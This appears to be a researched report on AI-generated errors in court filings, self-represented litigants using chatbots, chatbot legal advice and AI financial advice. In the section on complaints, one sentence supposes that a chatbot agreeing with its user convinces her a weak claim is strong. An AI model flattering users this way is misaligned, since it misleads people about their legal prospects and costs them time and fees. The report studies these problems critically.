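LoDuca's signature should have added a second check, but he relied on a colleague he had known for more than 25 years. Lawyers can similarly neglect their responsibility to check a filing when more than one firm works on it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over one brief. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility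 for its errors.

Schwartz could plead that ChatGPT was new to him, but later offenders have less of an excuse. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer who learned that one of his precedents was made up, promised not to repeat the error, and then repeated it. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned him in April 2026. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in the state in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. When the other side exposed them, the lawyer called them formatting errors and cited more. The reply brief acknowledged a serious error but cited still more nonexistent cases, bringing the total to 23.

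Lack of time is part of the explanation. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, mentions full caseloads, doubts about the work of junior staff and co-counsel, illness and family duties. Looking up one citation takes a minute or two, but a brief may contain dozens, and a lawyer who used AI because she was short of time will be tempted to skip checking them. Other lawyers misunderstood what their software did. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa, describes eight filings by lawyers for the insurer State Farm that cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who had used the AI believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked its own citations.

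None of these failures came from a lack of legal skill, so a lay user can avoid them almost as well as a lawyer can. She has to know that a model can invent a case, look up every citation without relying on the AI, and leave out any she can't find.

### Why searching real documents first does not end the problem

Companies that sell legal research tools responded with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for documents that resemble the user's question, then passes the text it finds and the question to a language model, which uses both to write an answer. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. The model no longer has to depend on what it retained from training, and the answer can link to the documents.

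In spring 2024, researchers tested three AI legal research tools on just over 200 questions, which they had registered publicly in advance to avoid picking ones the tools would fail. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on at least 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4, then a leading general model, did without search. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, but only 65% of its answers were correct and properly supported. These figures are out of date because the models and products have changed, but the ways in which the tools failed still matter.

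The search step can return the wrong document. Most retrieval systems look for similar wording, but a decision's legal force depends on which court made it, when, and how later courts treated it. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real opinion written by another judge. The plaintiff in that case was named William Luther, and the researchers think the similar name caused the error.

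The model can also misread the right document. A judicial opinion contains the losing side's arguments, rules that the court rejects and accounts of what lower courts decided, all in the same formal language as the ruling. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid, citing the decision that had struck it down.

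LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents. In an answer like the one about Missouri, the linked case is real and on the right subject, so checking that it exists won't reveal the error. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it, so the user had no citation to check for the claim most likely to be wrong.

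### What the database counts

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common the problem was. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

A case enters the database when a court or tribunal finds or implies that someone relied on material an AI had made up. Charlotin also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. One entry may cover a single bad citation or, like the New York appeal, 23. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. It covers the United States best, because court records are easier to obtain there.

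Most of the cases involve self-represented litigants. The American cases that Pfefferkorn downloaded in October 2025 included 160 involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers. By June 2026 the American total had reached 1,058, and the self-represented share was still about 60%, according to UNC Law Library.

Pfefferkorn traced the lawyers in her 114 cases to 129 firms and public offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 of the court records named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, but Westlaw's tools appeared in six and Lexis's in three, so specialised products did not protect every lawyer who used them.

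These shares do not show that small firms are more careless, because Pfefferkorn did not measure how many filings they produce in total. A large firm may also have staff who check citations before filing, so its lawyers could make the same mistakes without a judge seeing them.

### Is the problem shrinking?

In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* described hallucinations in filings as growing exponentially. Robert reports that cases fell in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. He also thinks the problem was never major: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

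Recording delays could account for much of the latest drop. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and some reach him late. His totals allow a rough estimate of how many. The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. If the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, courts had issued about 1,630 of the decisions now in the database by 17 May 2026. The database held 1,455 on that date, so about 175 were still missing. This estimate assumes that the quarterly figures cover all countries and date each case by its decision. The fourth quarter would have needed only about 100 more cases by 23 November to match the third quarter's pace, and late entries could supply all of them.

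The 19% fall between the first and third quarters is harder to dismiss, although late entries may shrink it too. Lower AI use probably doesn't explain it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while cases fall, either the tools invent fewer citations or people catch more of them before filing.

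Better models are a plausible cause, particularly now that many assistants search before they answer. But over the same period lawyers have also faced the threat of sanctions and new court rules, and have had automatic citation checkers available. The counts don't show how much each of these contributed. Judges may also be writing about these errors less often because they no longer find them surprising. Because decisions come some time after the filings they concern, each quarter's count partly reflects earlier tools and habits.

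The few thousand decisions on record, from dozens of countries, are a tiny part of all litigation. But UNC Law Library notes that the record includes only cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it. This gap matters more for errors that look like ordinary legal writing than for wholly invented cases, which an opponent can expose with a search.

### From fake cases to real cases that say something else

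Those subtler errors may be replacing the fake cases, as a Law.com report on the decline suggested in November 2026. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already remarked in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The database can't show how common these errors are, because Charlotin can count only the ones that courts notice.

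Writing for Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes into four kinds according to what can catch them. These kinds correspond closely to the existence, support, method and fit checks.

| Mistake | Example | What catches it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | The case does not exist | Citation Lookup, a free tool | Existence |
| Misstated case | The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the cited case with care | Support |
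| Bad law | A later court has overturned the case or set it aside | A commercial citator | Method |
| Weak argument | The brief gives up a point or drops an argument, to the client's cost | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Fit |

Citation Lookup is part of CourtListener, Free Law Project's public collection of court records. A user pastes in a citation and the tool takes her to the case at that volume and page. If she pastes in a whole paragraph, it looks up only the first citation. Software developers can use a related service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it can't find. Users still have to compare the case names, because an invented citation can lead to a real case. The page that ChatGPT gave for Varghese falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a real decision that has nothing to do with airlines. An empty result is not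 quite proof that a case is invented, since no collection is complete, but a litigant who can't find a case anywhere shouldn't cite it.

Looking up a citation only shows where to read the case. Reading it will expose a plain misstatement, but some misstatements take expertise to spot. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that, on a quick skim, a case in a related area of law may seem to confirm a point it does not establish. False quotations can be just as hard to catch. Above the Law reported on a lawyer whose AI had attributed the phrase "make a mockery of the law" to a Supreme Court decision, *Bostock*. The words came from other cases that *Bostock* cited, and a search for the exact phrase would have found it in what looked like the right place.

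Correcting a visible error in a filing can leave a more serious one in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false statements of law they contained, so a search of the new version for fake quotations would have found none.

A citator tracks what later courts have done to a decision. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, and Free Law Project is still building and testing a free one. Even a good citator can miss the problem when a case that is still valid describes another decision that has been overruled. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer on abortion law that cited a real case with a favourable citator signal but relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled.

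Weak arguments are the hardest errors for a lay user to catch. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, recently tested AI-written briefs against real court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, abandoned strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Harvey has a commercial stake in the results, and Free Law Project supplied the records, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, checking a brief's citations cannot reveal that an argument was dropped.

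### What courts require of the person who signs

The federal court punished Mata's lawyers under an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who files a document, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal claims have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Castel held that an invented opinion is not existing law, and that the signer's duty continues for as long as they keep defending the claim.

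By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had nonetheless told lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. Several Florida circuit courts adopted their own disclosure and certification requirements, which varied. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court replaced them with a single rule. Under *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration* (2026), the signer of a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

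Florida's rule on AI hallucinations in court filings took effect on 15 June. It lets courts sanction self-represented people as well as lawyers, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) lists possible penalties ranging from a reprimand or payment of the other side's fees to dismissal of the case. Before imposing a penalty, the court must notify the signer and give them a chance to be heard. The rule does not ban AI or require lawyers to disclose every use of it.

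For a non-expert supervisor, a duty to confirm that each cited case exists is better than a disclosure requirement. She can do that with a free search, whereas disclosing that she used ChatGPT would not tell the judge which of her citations were false. Certifying that cases are "accurately cited" requires more. The phrase clearly covers names, numbers and quotations, but if courts read it to cover what a case stands for, she may be certifying something she can't judge.

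Neither rule does much to prevent bad arguments. Castel's opinion quotes an earlier decision that "merely incorrect legal statements" are not sanctionable under Rule 11, and Florida's new wording covers only the authorities a filing names. A litigant whose AI omits her best argument but correctly cites only real cases has broken neither rule. She may lose, and she may never learn of the missing argument if neither her opponent nor the judge has reason to mention it.

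## How do people without lawyers fare when AI prepares their case?

When someone without a lawyer uses AI to draft a complaint, the first person with legal training to read it is usually the judge or the opposing lawyer, who sees it only after the filer has signed it.

For people without lawyers, the alternative to AI is often no help at all. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, cite an estimate by the Legal Services Corporation that 92% of the civil legal problems of low-income Americans get too little legal help or none. A complaint drafted by a chatbot may be worse than a lawyer's but still better than one the person would have written alone, or than no complaint at all.

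### More plaintiffs without lawyers

For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for roughly 11% of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* uses court records of about 2.8 million filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025 to compare the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The share of cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer was 11.33% before the release and 16.94% after it, and reached 22.30% in the last quarter of the data. After being almost flat, the share began to climb by about three percentage points a year, with no clear jump at the release, as one would expect if people took up a new tool gradually.

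*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found much the same in more than 4.5 million cases going back to 2005. Cases with a self-represented party averaged 23,210 a year through fiscal 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, account for nearly all the growth, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The number of cases with lawyers held roughly steady, which suggests that most of the new self-represented plaintiffs had not switched from using a lawyer, although new clients could have replaced those who did.

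The growth was also concentrated where help with drafting matters most. Shah and Levy grouped case types by how often people represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in types where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely changed where it was rare, such as patent and insurance. A civil rights plaintiff mainly has to set out what happened to her in the proper form, while a patent dispute requires expert witnesses and long exchanges of evidence.

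These findings don't prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone with an internet connection got the tools at about the same time and neither study had a comparable group without them. A change in legal-aid funding or in the public mood could also have sent more people to court. But that change would have had to happen almost everywhere, since the 2025 count of self-represented cases exceeded the highest annual count from before AI in all but six states. It would also have to have had the most effect on the kinds of cases that are easiest to draft. AI probably explains a large part of the rise, though nobody knows how much.

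### Looking for AI in the complaints

Both studies also searched for signs of AI in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a group of cases under other federal statutes. The study ranked each complaint on three features common in AI-generated prose: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flagged complaints whose average rank was above the 75th percentile.

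Some people wrote in the flagged style before ChatGPT existed, so the useful figure is the increase over the earlier rate. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI-written prose. The flag is only a guess based on style, so it can mislabel a careful human writer's complaint as AI-written, and it will miss a litigant who got her whole argument from a chatbot and put it in her own words.

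Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023, so false alarms seem rare. The share it flagged rose every year after that, from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. This is better evidence that AI text has reached the courts, but the sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people representing themselves, so it can't show which group used AI more. It also can't show how the cases ended.

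### Do these complaints fail more often?

Among the closed cases that Cohen-Sasson compared, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Cases with flagged complaints were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Yet the flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4.

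Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and a model can supply legal language more easily than an account of what happened to the plaintiff. If that is the problem, a plaintiff could confirm that every citation is real and accurate and still lose because her complaint includes too few facts about what happened to her. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weak cases they would once have dropped, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may convince her that a weak claim is strong.

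Timing could also explain part of the gap. AI use grew throughout the period, so flagged complaints tend to be newer. A new case that has already closed probably closed quickly, and many quick endings are dismissals. If courts dismissed weak cases within six months and took two years over the rest, almost all the cases filed last year that had already closed would be dismissals. Those cases would also contain more AI text than older ones, even if AI made no difference to the results. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that early endings may be over-represented and treats the findings as associations.

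Shah and Levy reduced this problem by giving every case the same amount of time. They took only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, and counted only those that closed within 180 days of filing. Outcomes hardly changed by that measure. Judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before AI and 63% after it, while the share that settled went from about 20% to 23%. Self-represented litigants clearly won less than 1% of the time in both periods.

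This method leaves out slow cases, which may include many of the stronger claims. It also averages over all self-represented litigants, so it could miss worse results among those who used AI. But it does show that these litigants already did very badly before AI, so their low success rate today is not evidence that AI harmed them.

Cohen-Sasson's win rates look higher, at 6.4% for flagged complaints and 8.4% for the others, because they count only cases that ended in a judgment for one side. The flagged group had 47 such cases, so 6.4% is three wins, too few to show whether AI helped or hurt.

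### What the extra cases bring

If the percentages stay the same while the number of cases grows, more people get something from going to court. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If AI accounts for all of that growth, it led to roughly five early dismissals for every two settlements. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on the value of the settlements, which the counts don't show, and on what the other plaintiffs lost, including their time and a $405 filing fee if the court did not waive it. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard can matter to people even when they lose.

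Many of these plaintiffs seem to be new to the courts. The primary plaintiff had not appeared before in Cohen-Sasson's sample in 79.4% of flagged cases, compared with 70.2% of other cases, so the pattern can't be explained by habitual litigants. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the newcomers were not mainly the poorest people.

When litigants use AI to prepare their own cases, judges and opponents also have more work. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries, which record the filings, orders and hearings in a case, to cases in 54 of the 94 federal district courts. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than they had before AI. The number of these cases grew, and entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2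 to 22.5 per case, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Cases did not take longer to close, but a litigant without a lawyer now has more documents to understand and answer, and more chances to miss an error.

Both studies cover only federal courts, which have demanding rules. State and local courts hear more than 90% of civil cases in the United States, usually under simpler rules, so AI drafting might work better there.

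### Advice that looks right

Court records contain little about what people did before they filed. Owens and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026, in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. In 77% of the posts, the AI drafted a document, such as a demand letter or a court motion.

Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned an independent check, and more than half of those posts described comparing several models. One user described making the models "argue with each other". In 19.6% of the discussions, the user asked the Reddit community to assess the AI's advice while they could still change course. Most posts mentioned neither kind of check. Some of these users may have checked without saying so, but Owens and colleagues conclude that people commonly acted because the advice sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

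Comparing answers from two models is a weak check. If the models disagree, the user knows that at least one is wrong, but they may agree because they learned the same mistake from similar training data or because she gave both the same incomplete account. People on a forum can ask about what she left out, but those who know the law may never see her post. Posts in technology forums drew an average of 38.4 replies, about 11% of which discussed the substance. Posts in legal forums drew an average of only 2.5 replies, though about 66% of them discussed the substance.

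Sounding like a lawyer can itself help people get what they want. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the relevant law. This helps a tenant with a sound claim avoid going to court, but the same letter could also work for a tenant with a bad claim if the landlord knew no more law than the tenant did. Half of the posts about disputes with an opponent who had no lawyer described a favourable result, compared with 25.8% where the opponent had one. People may be more likely to post about winning, so these are not success rates, but the difference is consistent with trained opponents being harder to impress.

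Some mistakes were easy to catch. One user nearly failed to serve legal papers on a defendant after relying on a court address the AI had made up, an error that a call to the court would have exposed.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested how lay people respond to legal advice when they can't see where it came from. They recruited 288 people in the UK for three experiments, using lawyers' and ChatGPT's answers to the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 9 whether they would feel confident acting on the advice. Those who did not know the source rated ChatGPT's answers higher, at 7.23 to the lawyers' 6.74. Those who knew it rated the two about equally. The second experiment repeated the hidden-source test with new participants and found a smaller gap in ChatGPT's favour, 7.08 to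 6.82.

In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. They did only slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be written by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

The differences in confidence are small, and the researchers did not assess whether the advice was correct. Their examples show how hard the advice can be to judge. In one, a local council rejected a homeowner's plan for a metal fence and told him to use plain timber. ChatGPT advised him to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the legal height limits does not need planning permission, and that limits on colour or material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. ChatGPT's answer cited real Acts, so looking them up would not have been enough to reveal the problem.

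Another question referred to a "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name as though it were correct, while the lawyer worked out that the questioner probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A lay reader could have caught the error by searching for the law.

People often sound more cautious when researchers ask them directly. One respondent in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, wrote of AI, "I would never rely on it in a legal dispute." The respondent preferred to research the matter themselves or ask someone who knew the subject, but many people who represent themselves have nobody to ask.

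### Should chatbots give legal advice?

American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's situation. Anyone else may explain the law in general terms, but going further is the unauthorised practice of law. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 chatbots on scenarios from 65 court decisions about this boundary. In each scenario, a user described a legal problem and asked for the kind of help the court had reserved for lawyers.

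Of the replies, 58.4% gave legal advice, and newer models gave it more often. Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 before it removed legal advice as a hazard from its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The models also differ in other ways, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap.

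The 58.4% figure measures how often chatbots gave advice, not how often the advice was bad, and the researchers wrote the requests to draw out advice. To judge quality, four lawyers each read ten conversations. They found incomplete and sometimes dangerous advice, and said the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts. Some immigration advice included steps that could make migrants more visible to officials seeking to deport them. Someone who gets bad advice from a lawyer can sue for malpractice, but generally can't bring that claim against a nonlawyer.

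Most replies (81.0%) suggested a lawyer or another outside source of help, but such suggestions became less common after the first exchange. They are also of little use to someone who turned to a chatbot because she couldn't afford a lawyer.

In a pending lawsuit against OpenAI, Nippon, the insurer that Dela Torre faced in court, alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising her and drafting dozens of her filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool".

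New York Senate Bill 7263, introduced in April 2025, would bar chatbot "proprietors" from providing substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give. According to Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, the term covers anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses it to others. Users could sue for the damage they suffered. PPC Land reports that telling users they are talking to a machine would not protect the proprietor.

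Escher and colleagues describe a 1999 ruling in Texas that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing documents such as wills, amounted to practising law. The state legislature responded by exempting software that carried a disclaimer.

StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots* reported that the New York bill passed the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee 6–0. As of March 2026 it was still a proposal. An opinion article that month, Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), supported action against chatbots that pose as lawyers and invent bar numbers. But it argued that the bill goes much further and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional advice begins.

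A ban would also affect people who can't afford lawyers more than those who can. They would lose help with drafting and gain a right to sue that they might need a lawyer to use. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that wilful violators might have to pay the user's legal fees, which would ease that problem in some cases. Escher and colleagues also cite earlier research in which complaints about unlicensed practice came more often from lawyers than from consumers, and most enforcement officials reported few serious injuries in a given year. However, that research concerned human advisers, and a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to far more people.

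The bill's definition of a proprietor could also cover charities. In 2023 the Czech group Frank Bold offered the public free answers from GPT-4, supported by the group's own legal guides. Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, used a model to sort the 3,847 queries and found that about 65% were requests for information about the law and 35% were requests for advice on what to do. Under a rule like New York's, a similar service would have to refuse many of the requests for advice or risk a lawsuit, while the company that licensed the model to it would be exempt.

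Escher and colleagues want regulators to enforce existing law or set standards for chatbots, while some scholars would exempt chatbots that pass certification. Certification seems better suited to the faults the lawyers found. An examiner can test whether a chatbot asks about immigration status or a filing deadline before it recommends what to do, and a developer can correct it if it doesn't. A ban would stop some of the dangerous advice, but it would also keep a tenant from getting the letter that gets her fee waived.

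## What can savers and investors check when AI handles their money?

A saver who follows an AI's plan for her pension can look up the funds in it and their fees. But much financial advice consists of judgements about her future, which she can't check this way, and she may wait decades to see how the plan turns out. She also has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer in a lawsuit, who has a reason to look for faults in whatever an AI wrote.

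### Why results come too late to correct the advice

In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain imagines Suzy, a 63-year-old retiree who asks a chatbot when to claim Social Security and how to limit the tax on her retirement savings. She gets a calm, confident answer and never calls a financial planner. The answer may have ignored her spouse's poor health, or the higher Medicare premiums she would face two years later. Jain calls financial advice a credence good, economists' term for a service whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after receiving it. A tax mistake may stay hidden until an audit.

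Even a saver who keeps careful records would struggle to judge an AI's advice by its results. Suppose her investments return 6% a year on average, and a typical year lands 15 percentage points above or below that. Over 20 years, luck will typically move her average return by about 3.4 points (15 divided by the square root of 20). If bad advice costs her one point a year, $20,000 grows to about $53,000 instead of $64,000, but she can't tell that loss from bad luck. If the lost point is a fee, though, she can find it on the fund's fact sheet before she invests.

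### When every statement is true

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) describes the suitability standard for financial advisers, whose advice must reflect both a client's willingness to bear risk and her capacity to bear it. Willingness covers her tolerance for losses and her aims. Capacity depends on her resources, how long she can leave the money invested and how soon she might need cash. For example, a client may be willing to risk next year's rent but lack the capacity to lose it.

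Advice can fail this standard even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a saver with $20,000 asks an agent where to invest it. The agent recommends a broad stock-market fund in an ordinary taxable account. It reports that the fund has returned an average of 6% a year after fees, while a savings account pays 3%. In this invented example, both figures are correct and investment gains are taxed at 20%.

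The saver didn't mention that she has unused room in a tax wrapper, an account whose growth isn't taxed, and the agent didn't ask. If her $20,000 grows at 6% a year for 20 years, it becomes $64,143 (20,000 × 1.06²⁰). In the ordinary account, she would owe 20% of the $44,143 gain, or $8,829, in tax that she wouldn't owe in the wrapper.

Suppose that she needs the money in two years for a deposit on a flat. The wrapper hardly matters, because the tax on two years' gain of $2,472 would be $494. The danger is that the market falls before she buys. If shares drop by 30%, she will have $14,000, whereas the savings account would have held $21,218 before tax. She could confirm the fund's name, its record and all the arithmetic and still miss this risk, because it depends on facts that are in neither her question nor the answer.

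A lay user can redo many of the sums in financial work with a calculator or spreadsheet, but usually can't test the judgements behind them.

| Task | What she can recompute or look up | What she can't test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return | Whether the amounts match her documents and add up | Whether the law allows a deduction, or whether one is missing |
| Choice of fund | The fee, and what it costs over 20 years | Whether the fund's risks suit her |
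| Pension projection | What a sum grows to at a given rate | Whether the assumed return and inflation are reasonable |
| Trade or payment | The amount, price and recipient | Whether the trade was a sensible one |

She can at least find out how much the result depends on a judgement, such as the choice of growth rate. If the $20,000 grows at 4% instead of 6%, she ends up with $43,822, about a third less. She still doesn't know which rate is right, but she knows not to plan her retirement around the higher one.

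### Many facts about the client, one that counts

A saver who describes their full situation to an AI may still get advice that ignores most of it. Ross and Lo created 1,000 fictional clients who varied in age, income, savings, debt, family and other characteristics. They kept these nearly uncorrelated, so a rich client was about as likely to be young as old. Four OpenAI models then built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products.

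To see what drove the choices, the researchers fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted each allocation from the client's facts, and measured what fraction of the prediction came from each fact. They then added up the squares of these fractions. The total would be 0.1 if ten facts counted equally, and 1 if the prediction depended on a single fact. For the money GPT-4o put into shares, the total was 0.78, with 88% of the prediction coming from the client's self-reported risk tolerance.

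Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse. It was weaker in the newer GPT-5.4, where risk tolerance supplied 55% of the weight for shares. Requiring the models to search the web helped only in some cases, and it made three of the four models recommend more similar portfolios to different clients.

The study doesn't show how much money such advice would lose, because no single portfolio is correct for a given client. Risk tolerance should count for a lot, and Ross and Lo acknowledge that earlier researchers considered a similar pattern broadly appropriate. But risk tolerance measures only how willing someone is to take risks. Someone who calls herself aggressive after a good year in the markets may have no savings to fall back on, and an adviser who relies mainly on that word will give her too much risk.

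### What people ask, and what following the answers would do

Real users give an AI far less information than a full client profile contains. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to an AI for help with spending and investing, and kept 952 responses. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

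The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 until death. Each year, the simulation drew a message written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced details such as income and savings with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered, a second model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest, and the simulation added a year of pay, job changes and market returns.

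Even though the model relies on simple rules, following its advice would improve on what many people do now. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had under $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone invested in stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and almost everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. The share of wealth in stocks fell after about age 45, as standard theory recommends. Tests with Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

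The advice was worse when circumstances changed. After a job loss, simulated income fell by about half and recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, even though people had savings meant for such a time. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below the popular rule of thumb of 4% of wealth, which left people spending less than they could afford. GPT-5.2 also rarely advised rebalancing, which means selling some of what has grown to restore the intended mix of investments. Users can check whether they need to rebalance once a year by comparing the share of their money in stocks with the share they chose.

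What people wrote also affected the advice they got. Messages from people who had not used AI for financial advice before led to 5.7% less wealth at age 60 than messages from those who had. The gap was 4.1% both between women and men and between people who missed at least one question on a financial literacy test and those who missed none. To find the source of the gender gap, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two thirds of the difference in recommended stock funds came from what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the label alone. A woman could not detect the label's effect from her own answer because she would not see what the AI would have told a man.

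When the researchers supplied all the financial facts and asked for professional life-cycle planning, the advice protected spending better after a job loss but still neglected rebalancing. Users may also be more open with an AI than with a person. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* reports research in which embarrassment about frivolous spending made people less willing to open up to a human adviser.

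A saver can also use Ross and Lo's method on a small scale by asking the same question with a two-year horizon and again with a thirty-year one, to see whether the recommendation changes. She should ask each version a few times, because the answers vary by chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues put identical messages through their procedure five times, the recommended share in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. If the recommendation barely changes with the horizon, she has good reason to distrust it. A clear change shows only that the model took the horizon into account, not that it did so well.

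These results apply to people who follow the advice exactly, but real investors intervene. Choukhmane and colleagues cite early evidence from an AI-powered investment adviser, where users who intervened more did worse after adjusting for risk. The deference test predicts this for people who override the advice on a hunch, although some users may have intervened because their investments were already doing badly.

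### Conversations that correct a belief or harden it

Someone who has a mistaken belief about investing will probably ask for advice that fits it. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three preregistered studies that tested whether talking to an AI helps correct such beliefs. Participants rated ten common misconceptions, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts the market, from −100 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). They were not told that these were misconceptions. Each participant then discussed the one they believed most with a version of GPT-4o that was given arguments collected from finance professors and instructed to change the participant's mind.

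In the first study, with 239 participants after exclusions, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that participants also discussed. The change remained ten days later among those who returned. The third study, with 289 participants, varied how sophisticated the arguments were. Arguments well below a participant's level shifted beliefs by about 29 points less than arguments matched to it, and participants found them less convincing.

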